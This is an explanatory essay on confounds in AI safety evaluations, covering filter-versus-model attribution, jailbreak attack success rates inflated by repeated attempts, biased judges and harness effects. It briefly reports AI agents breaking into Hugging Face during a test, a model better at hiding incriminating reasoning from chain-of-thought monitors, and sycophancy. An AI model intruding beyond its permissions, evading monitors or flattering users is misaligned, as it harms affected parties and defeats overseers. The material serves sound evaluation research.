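# Confounds in Comparisons of AI Safety Evaluations, and the Role of Unpublished Internal Testing

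## Safety comparisons and how confounds arise

An AI safety evaluation is a test of the risks that come with building, releasing or using an AI system. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models before release, and government institutes, academics and private firms test them too. Many of their published findings are comparisons, for example that a new model refuses more dangerous requests than its predecessor, or that one safeguard stops more attacks than another. Such a comparison supports its conclusion only if the two tests were alike in everything else that could have affected the scores. If something else differed, the comparison has a confound, and a reader cannot tell which difference produced the result.

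Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have long had terms for confounds and methods for dealing with them. AI testing is a younger field, and its practices are less settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in January 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

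A safety test can support a claim about a system's capability, such as finding an unknown security flaw in a program, or about how well a safeguard holds when someone tries to get past it. A claim that compares two systems depends on two tests instead of one.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people can do with it. A chatbot may answer virology questions correctly but be of little use to someone who could have found the same answers online. Red-teaming, in which testers try to break through safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to a model, are both tests of use. All of these tests measure the risk indirectly, because researchers can't carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps.

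### From task to published score

An evaluation protocol is the full specification of how a test is run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes the parts of a protocol in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is mainly for automated capability tests and does not cover red-teaming, but most of the same parts appear in all kinds of safety tests.

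In an invented example, a team wants to know how often a chatbot helps with fraud. The team first defines "help" as giving an answer that a swindler could use as it stands. "An unsafe answer" would be too vague a definition, because two readers would apply it differently. The team then writes 200 requests and chooses the wording around them, the version of the model, how much reasoning the model may do, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. It also records whether the safeguards are on or off. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it, and that answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero.

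A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how the harness affects safety scores across 60,112 records.

The same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next, so the team sends each request five times and collects 1,000 answers in total. A judge then decides which answers are failures. The judge may be a person, but in automated tests it is often another language model following a written rubric. The International Network advises testers to check a model judge's verdicts against human verdicts on a representative sample.

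Suppose the judge marks 60 answers as failures, and those answers came from 30 of the requests. The team can publish 6%, the share of harmful answers, or 15%, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer at least once in five attempts. Both numbers are correct, but they have different estimands (an estimand is the exact quantity that testers want a score to estimate). The 6% estimates the chance that a single attempt produces a harmful answer, and the 15% estimates the chance that at least one of five attempts does.

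Many teams also practise elicitation before the final run, rewording prompts and adjusting settings to draw out the system's strongest performance or worst behaviour. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for this tuning, reserving the other 20–30% for the reported score, and recording every setting tried. The record matters when comparing two models because, if the team spent three weeks on one and an afternoon on the other, a gap between their scores may reflect only the difference in effort. The order of the tests and the method of analysis, which make up the rest of the protocol, can also differ between tests.

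### What makes a difference a confound

A confound is a difference between two test conditions, other than the one under study, that could also explain the difference in results. Suppose a team tested one model on Monday and another on Thursday. The day is a confound only if something about it could affect the scores, such as a change to the judge's rubric on Wednesday. A judge's leniency affects scores a great deal, but it doesn't confound the comparison if it is the same for both models.

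Whether a difference is a confound also depends on the claim. A customer choosing between last year's product and this year's may not care whether an improvement came from the model or from a filter around it, so comparing the two finished products is appropriate. The same comparison is confounded when someone cites it as evidence of the filter's effect.

The International Network asks for identical scoring in every comparison, but says that how far testers should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so identical prompts can understate what the second model is able to do. Testers who want each model's best performance may give each its own prompt, but they then need to put equal effort into eliciting that performance from each model.

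Comparing scores from different sources easily introduces confounds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models this way and lists the differences between the public tests used for its table: prompts, judges, assumptions about the attacker, numbers of attempts and reporting conventions. The paper acknowledges that the table alone cannot support a confirmatory comparison, which would require a common protocol and fixed versions of the source data.

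Random error is the scatter in scores that comes from testing a limited number of requests and from chance in the model's answers. When the team repeats the test, random error may raise the score one time and lower it the next, whereas a confound that stays in place keeps shifting it in the same direction.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports an audit of 15 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The auditors searched records of runs for protocol flaws relevant to the score, such as hidden tests the agent could read or a published fix it could copy. They found no such flaws in the 139 records from MLS-Bench Lite, but found them in 331 of the 494 records (67%) from Frontier Science. When they compared two models, access to the answers was the dominant kind of flaw for both. A ranking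 of two such models could be free of confounds and still reveal little about their ability, because both could get the answers without solving the tasks.

A comparison can be confounded without any dishonesty. Both figures may be accurate, and the developer may state openly that two things changed at once. In deliberate misreporting, by contrast, someone publishes a figure that they know to be false or hides a fact in order to mislead.

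### Two published numbers and two missing ones

In another invented case, a company tests its old chatbot, which has no filter, and finds that it gives harmful answers to 20% of dangerous requests. The company then releases a new model and at the same time adds a filter, a separate program that blocks answers it classifies as dangerous. The new product gives harmful answers to 8% of the same requests, according to the same judge. The company announces that its filter has cut failures by more than half.

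Each of the two models can be tested with or without the filter, which gives four possible tests. The company has run two of them, and the table shows two possible sets of results for the others.

| Condition | Published? | If the filter did all the work | If the new model did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no filter | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Old model, filter | No | 8% | 20% |
| New model, no filter | No | 20% | 8% |
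| New model, filter | Yes | 8% | 8% |

The published numbers fit both columns. If *x* is the failure rate of the old model with the filter, then adding the filter to the old model lowers the rate by 20 − *x* points, and replacing the old model with the new one lowers it by another *x* − 8 points. These reductions add up to 12 whatever *x* is, so the 12-point drop contains no information about *x*.

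If the filter caused the entire safety improvement, the company could protect users of the old model right away by switching the filter on for them, and it should worry about any customer who gets the new model unfiltered. If the new model caused the entire improvement, the filter only adds expense and perhaps blocks some harmless answers.

The missing values need not lie between 8% and 20%. The new model might fail on 35% of requests without its filter, in which case the company has released a more dangerous model behind a good filter, and an attacker who gets around the filter will have access to it. The two changes may also overlap. If the old model with the filter fails on 10% of requests, and so does the new model without it, each change alone removes ten percentage points, but both together remove only twelve because they largely prevent the same failures. The filter then removes ten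 points on the old model and two on the new one, so its contribution can't be given as a single number.

A larger sample would give the company a more precise estimate of the combined effect of its two changes, but it would not show how much of the drop came from the filter. With 1,000 independent requests in each test, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 9 to 15 points. With 100,000 in each, it runs from about 11.7 to 12.3.

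Testing the two missing combinations, the old model with the filter and the new model without it, on the same requests would help. Matching, which means making the conditions alike in every respect the testers can name, deals with confounds such as a different judge or a different number of attempts. The company in the example had already matched its requests and its judge, but it still could not separate the effect of the model from that of the filter because it had no filtered old model to compare with the filtered new one.

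Randomising assigns each request or human tester to a condition by chance, so that even differences nobody thought of tend to balance out. If the company flips a coin to send each request either to the old unfiltered product or to the new filtered one, the model and the filter still change together, so it needs one coin for the model and another for the filter. Randomising matters most when people take part in the test, because they differ in ways that testers cannot fully list. CSET cites a study by the research organisation RAND on planning biological attacks, in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. If most of the experts had been assigned to one group, the effect of their skill could have been mistaken for an effect of the model.

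Real comparisons can have the same confound as the invented one. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, that attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Something evidently worked, and OpenAI disclosed both changes, but the two figures don't show how much each contributed. It may be possible to test the older model with at least some of the newer safeguards, because OpenAI is applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra as well, according to the Spanish outlet OKDiario in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Testing the new model with the old safeguards would be harder, because OpenAI counts model training among its defences and nobody can simply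 switch off the training of a finished model.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that the company ran with its production safeguards off. OpenAI later examined the missing condition, in which the safeguards were on. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the right comparison to attempt, but the evidence is a reconstruction by the company whose safeguards are in question.

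### System cards and release decisions

Most readers find such comparisons in a system card, the report a developer publishes, often on the day of release, about a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Some companies call it a model card or model report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on the model's training, its use inside the company, its biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes a statement in which OpenAI describes the evaluations in its cards as "one part" of its decisions about safety and deployment.

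These documents rely heavily on comparisons with earlier models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2, the level at which a model could help people make novel chemical or biological weapons. It based this partly on results that differed only modestly from those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and it released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two other predecessors. A modest difference is reassuring only if Anthropic tried as hard to draw out the new model's abilities as it had the old one's. This concern applies less to a second reason for the conclusion, which is that several weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 had not improved.

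Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result applies to the model alone, and measuring how often the protected product would comply requires a test with the safeguards on.

OpenAI made several comparisons when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own risk framework. In one, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques. The figures support the claim that Astra refuses more of these requests than Sol, but they don't show that the new techniques are the reason, because the two models differ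 in other ways and the comparison doesn't include an Astra trained without those techniques. Training a second frontier model costs much more than switching off a filter, so smaller models trained both ways would be the practical substitute.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. If the flags depended on that reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, which makes this explanation less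 likely for ordinary coding work. Checking each model's actions, without its reasoning, in a random sample of unflagged tasks would help show whether Astra misbehaved less or was harder to catch.

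## Attack success rates that count different things

Red teams often publish their findings as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that testers got a system to fulfil under a stated rule for counting success. A goal is typically a request that the model ought to refuse, and a jailbreak is a method of getting an answer anyway. Researchers compare success rates to rank jailbreaks, models and safeguards. The name is misleading because the rate is a share of goals, not attacks. Under one common rule, a goal counts as a full success even if the tester failed 391 times before succeeding once.

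Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the work as a position paper in 2025. They hold that two rates can show which system is safer, or which attack works better, if their estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate) are comparable and each rate validly measures its own estimand.

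Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Suppose the treatments are equally good, and a fifth of the surviving patients on each die every year. Then 64% of patients on the new treatment are alive after two years, and 51% on the standard treatment are alive after three. The new treatment appears to be 13 points better, and enrolling more patients would only make this false gap look more certain. No competent medical researcher would make this comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that its equivalent is common in red teaming.

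To define the estimand of a jailbreak test, testers have to specify what counts as a harmful answer, how to count repeated attempts, which population of requests they want to draw conclusions about, and what the attacker knows and may do.

### 392 responses against one

The paper's main case comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with an established one. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the new method scored 0.89 and the established one 0.31. However, the team generated 392 responses to each request with the new method, eight under each of 49 settings, and only one with the established method.

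To see how much the extra attempts matter, let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *K* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times, or (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. A method that works once in a hundred tries would score 1% if every attempt is counted separately, and 98% if one success in 392 attempts is enough.

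| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Huang's team had a scoring program choose the most promising of the 392 responses, and the judge ruled on that one alone. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as equivalent to counting any success among the 392 because, in their own experiments, letting the judge choose the response raised the rate only modestly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt to earlier failures.

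The new method may still be better, but the figures of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show whether it is, because no one knows what the established method would have scored with 392 chances. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. The established method took 500 steps to reach its final version for each request, so Huang's team could have tested the versions from 392 of those steps and counted the request as a success if any of them worked.

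The better counting rule depends partly on how many attempts an attacker can make. If an attacker can send a request hundreds of times unnoticed, the chance of at least one success across those attempts is more relevant, whereas the chance per attempt is closer to what matters if the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages.

### Equal averages, unequal risks

A real test has many requests, and they don't all have the same *p*. Two models might each give harmful answers to 20% of 100 requests on the first attempt. If the first model always answers the same 20 requests and always refuses the other 80, its rate is still 20% after 49 attempts at each request. If the second has a 20% chance of answering any request on each attempt, a tester will almost certainly have harmful answers to all 100 after 49 attempts at each.

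Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they repeated Huang's experiment with 49 responses to each request under each setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature. For many requests the chance of a harmful answer had fallen, but more requests had moved from practically no chance to a small one, which was often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. This partly contradicts Huang's claim that some settings make the models more vulnerable, at least if "vulnerable" refers to a single response. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate did rise more clearly with temperature.

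Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how the chance of success per attempt, *p*, varies between requests. They use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests for which all *K* attempts have failed eventually shrinks in proportion to *K*^−*c*, where a small *c* means that many requests have a *p* close to 0. This decline is much slower than if all requests had the same *p*. In one of their simulations, *c* is 0.4 and the average *p* is 9%. If *p* were 9% for every request, 100 attempts would produce at least one success on practically all of them. With the simulated variation, about 74% of requests have had a success after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000.

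Rankings can therefore change with the number of attempts, even when both methods get the same number. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, Feng and colleagues found that one method had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. Comparing the two at one attempt each is fair for that number only. Publishing the rate at several values of *K* shows where the order changes, and testers need not run every attempt to do so. Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts from data on 100, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with twelve for a simpler baseline.

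Nguyen and colleagues report a larger reversal, but it is harder to interpret. They compared two methods on 50 requests to Vicuna-7B, an open model. The first method led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second could generate only one. It trailed by 50 points when both could generate up to five. However, the researchers had also changed how the first method's attempts were organised, and they acknowledge that they cannot attribute the reversal to the number of responses alone. They don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

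### Asking again without a jailbreak

If repetition alone raises a success rate, a jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should be compared with 50 repetitions of the plain request. A large 2024 study by Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with roughly 50 attempts at each request, but in its baseline each model answered the unmodified request only once.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, using the same 160 unmodified requests. Chu's team had reported a success rate of 0.31 with one response per request. With 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, the rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 ± 0.04 on that model, and most of the others below 0.6.

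The five-point gap between 0.83 and 0.88 does not measure what the best jailbreak adds. The two teams used different judges, so Chouldechova and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, although they expect the judges to mostly agree. A temperature of 2.0 also makes a model choose its words far more randomly than in Huang's original experiments, which stopped at 1.0, and a judge might mistake some garbled answers for compliance.

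The choice of judge made a large difference when Nguyen's team sent 50 unmodified requests to the same model 100 times each, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. A program that looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes. A language model that also rated answers on how specific and convincing they were counted only half. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Even the stricter count suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

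### One name for several quantities

Besides the number of attempts, papers differ in how they combine results from different versions of an attack. Suppose a team tries three versions of an attack on the same 100 requests. The versions succeed on 40, 30 and 20 requests, and together they succeed on 70 different ones. The team could report 30% (the average of the three), 40% (the rate for the best version) or 70% (the share of requests on which any version worked). Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the label "Top-1" for the best version's rate, while others use it for the share of requests on which any version worked.

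The best version's rate also depends on whether the team chose that version using the same requests it reports results on. If twenty versions each had a true success rate of 30%, and their results on 100 requests varied independently, the highest score would typically be about 39%. The version with that score would still have an expected score of 30% on 100 new requests. A rival with a true rate of 35%, tested only once, would probably look worse than that version even though it is better.

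Readers often cannot tell which quantity a paper reports. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were frequently ambiguous and that the code released with papers often left out the calculation. One kind of rate usually cannot be converted into another afterwards unless the testers kept the result of every attempt. A log of successes per request is enough to compute the rate for one attempt, or for any number of attempts smaller than the number the testers made.

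### Requests that break no policy

Even if two success rates estimate the same quantity, the test requests may not represent the harmful requests the testers have in mind. Chu's team wrote its 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, with ten in each of 16 categories. Some models answered between 80% and 94% of the requests in certain categories without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

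Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time of the study. Complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and clearly would not in two. Several requests asked whether the model could produce campaign material, and a model can truthfully say yes without producing any. Chu's team had reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition". Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

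The classification is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's policy prohibited "facilitating" political campaigning as well as doing it, so a strict reader could move some of the seven borderline requests into the first group. The two clear non-violations and the dating question are harder to defend as tests of safety.

Harmless requests can distort a comparison even if both models receive the same ones. A model that gives dating advice would have a higher "attack success rate" than a model that refuses, and a reader would mistake the more helpful model for the more dangerous one.

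Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because the requests in one may be much easier to refuse than those in another. A model that fails more often on political requests than on violent ones may have weaker political safeguards, or may have been tested with subtler political requests. If both sets are representative samples of what users send, the rates at least show which kind of harmful answer is more frequent in use.

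### Judges that err more on one system

The same judge may be more lenient towards one model than another, because one model's answers may be harder for it to classify.

Let *a* be the true share of a system's answers that are harmful. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that it flags as harmful. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The harmful answers contribute TPR × *a* to the published rate. The harmless ones make up 1 − *a* of the total and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). With one answer per request, the expected published rate is therefore:

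TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. These scores require a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. With 1,000 answers from each, the counts are as follows.

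| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless answers | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Published success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system. On A, most are harmful answers it misses, while on B, most are harmless answers it flags. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, so a reader told only that the judge was 80% accurate on both systems couldn't tell that the 14-point gap is false. A significance test wouldn't reveal this either, because the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

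Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Judges' errors can also vary with the jailbreak. In Nguyen's study, one method succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the search for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to the language model. The researchers read 50 of that method's final responses from one model and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping.

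If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

*a* = (published rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, with error rates estimated from a sample of human-labelled answers.

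The sample has to include answers from each system under comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. In the example, averaging the error rates over the two systems gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. With these averages, the formula puts system A at 38% and system B at 62%, so the correction widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. The formula is also unstable when the judge is poor. If TPR and FPR are only 0.1 apart, a two-point error in the published rate becomes a twenty-point error in the corrected rate.

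Some judges may be that poor on adversarial material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. The judges' accuracy varied with the combination of model and attack, and was on average only slightly better than chance. They might do better on a full set of responses. To save labour, the researchers had people label only the 6,642 responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The study is better evidence of how often flags are correct. In one case, the attack with the highest published success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. This adjustment is rough, because it can only lower a rate and ignores harmful answers that the first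 judge missed.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, which is again 0.98, so the jailbreak would appear to succeed on nearly every request. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) recommend that testers who make many attempts allow for the judge's false positives and, where they can, check the apparent successes by hand.

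### Noise in comparisons of attacks and defences

In their position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Beyer and colleagues address random error as well as bias. Commonly used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items, and some studies test as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. For two such attacks tested on separate samples of 150, a gap of up to about 11 points could easily be due to chance.

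A 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than its competitors and refused fewer harmless requests. A later re-analysis, using numbers read off a chart, estimated that o1 handled 274 of 313 jailbreak attempts safely, against 247 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would occur about 0.4% of the time. On harmless requests, o1 answered 232 of 250 and Claude answered 222, a gap that chance would produce about 12% of the time.

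The first of these results depended on an automated judge. Guan's team also published results from human graders on the jailbreak test, who scored o1 at 92% and Claude at 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The automated judge had understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by only 4.5, so most of o1's apparent advantage came from the judge's uneven errors. Beyer and colleagues consider the original paper's findings sound as a whole, but only because it also used larger internal datasets. An outside reader could not have confirmed the claim from the public tests alone.

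Small differences in software add to the uncertainty. The team ran one attack on one model, with the same 100 requests, in several configurations that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when the researchers left out the model's standing instructions. Chance may account for part of the range, since 71% and 85% are the extremes of five results on only 100 requests. But a researcher who copies a rival method's score from its original paper instead of rerunning the method may easily be comparing two configurations.

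The team's largest experiment compared two popular judges on 5,269,564 responses from 25 models under ten attacks. One judge was stricter throughout. The gap between the judges' success rates varied, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models, so the choice of judge could change a ranking, which a uniform gap would not do. The team had no human labels for these responses, so it couldn't tell which judge was wrong. Some of the disagreement may come from the judges' different definitions of a successful jailbreak, in which case they were measuring different quantities.

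A filter that blocks every message would have an attack success rate of zero, so comparisons of defences also need to measure how often each one refuses harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to report both rates. They also warn that a defence will look stronger than it is if its developers trained it on requests similar to those in the test.

The paper includes a defence of current practice. Small tests are cheap and let academics without much computing power try out ideas quickly. A large enough effect will show up even in 50 requests. Automated judges are imperfect, but people cannot read five million responses, and machine learning has advanced in other areas despite flawed measures. These arguments have some force against random error but are weaker against confounds, which can also produce large effects. Comparing 392 attempts with one could have produced the gap between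 0.89 and 0.31.

### Red teaming without rates

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt much red teaming from their argument, because many testers are looking for examples of failure, including unanticipated kinds, rather than measuring how common failures are. A single harmful answer proves that the system can produce it, whether it took one attempt or 392, and the developer can start on a fix without knowing the rate. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The testers still need a definition of harm, or they may report harmless output, such as a list of dating tips, as a vulnerability.

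## Question format, harness, budget and scoring rules

In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same AI model on the same maths problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but their results differed. Together, the institutes traced the discrepancy to how their software read the model's answers and how much text they let the model write. David Gringras describes the episode in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 LessWrong post. The episode led him to measure how much such details affect safety scores.

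### Four ways of running the same model

Gringras put 2,617 test questions to six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from four benchmarks (fixed sets of test items):

- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.
- BBQ describes people from different social groups and checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes, especially when the passage doesn't contain the answer.
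- A set of opinion questions checks for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user has expressed.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, check whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses. In the ReAct harness, the model can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each one separately, and combines the results. Gringras publicly registered his main hypotheses before he collected the data. The October 2026 version of his paper analyses 60,112 scored answers.

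| Way of running the model | Safe answers | Change from direct access, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Gringras decided in advance to treat differences under two points as practically equivalent, so only map-reduce made a meaningful difference on average. Its largest losses were on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and BBQ. On TruthfulQA, correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

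One reason is that the harness usually dropped the answer options from the sub-questions. If a question asks which of four statements about cracking one's knuckles is true, a sub-question might ask only what happens when people crack their knuckles. In the records Gringras traced, at most 4% of sub-question prompts contained the options. The options returned at the final step, but by then the model was combining answers to sub-questions that had usually left them out.

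Gringras also tested a version of map-reduce that included the options with every sub-question. According to his post, which uses figures from the study's March version, this recovered 40% to 89% of the loss, depending on the model. The October version doesn't estimate how much of the 7.3-point loss came from missing options and how much from worse reasoning, because the test with restored options covered only two of the four benchmarks. Someone who runs multiple-choice questions through a harness that leaves out the options should still expect the full loss. But the comparison can't show that delegation makes a model less safe, because the harness also changed the task.

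On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the average, but Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus's lead over Llama shrank from 38 points with direct access to about two under map-reduce. The measured gap between the models thus depended heavily on the harness, even though each comparison tested both models the same way.

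Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions Opus wrote. About half mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7% of the time when they did and 46.0% of the time when they didn't. Mentioning the user's views may have prompted Opus to say what the user wanted to hear. But Opus may also have mentioned those views on the questions where it was already most likely to agree, and Gringras doesn't claim to have found the cause.

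### Benchmarks and average scores

The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variation in outcomes in this study, about 33 times as much as the choice of harness, which accounted for 0.5%. This ratio is of little use for comparing models. With direct access, 90.8% of answers were safe on BBQ and 33.8% on the sycophancy questions, but if one benchmark is harder than another for every model, the models' ranking doesn't change. Gringras attributes another 1.9% of the variation to particular combinations of model and benchmark, which is more relevant because these can change a ranking. The harness can also have large effects on individual scores even though its average effect is small. DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four ways of running it.

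Developers and customers may want a single safety score for each model. Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient to measure how reliable such a score would be. The coefficient ranges from 0, where differences between the models' average scores depend entirely on the tester's choice of benchmarks and harnesses, to 1, where they reflect only stable differences between the models. His estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

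The interval is too wide to show either that the average is worthless or that it is reliable. The calculation uses only five models, and leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. Gringras concludes that the evidence doesn't support basing a release decision on one composite score, which is a weaker claim than saying no composite could work.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

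In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models 220 questions, once with answer options and once without. He included two sets of questions that don't measure safety, one on facts about AI and one from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
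| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety tests, the models scored roughly 5 to 20 points higher when the questions were open-ended than when they were multiple-choice. The ranking also changed on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 had the highest multiple-choice score and Opus 4.6 had the highest open-ended score.

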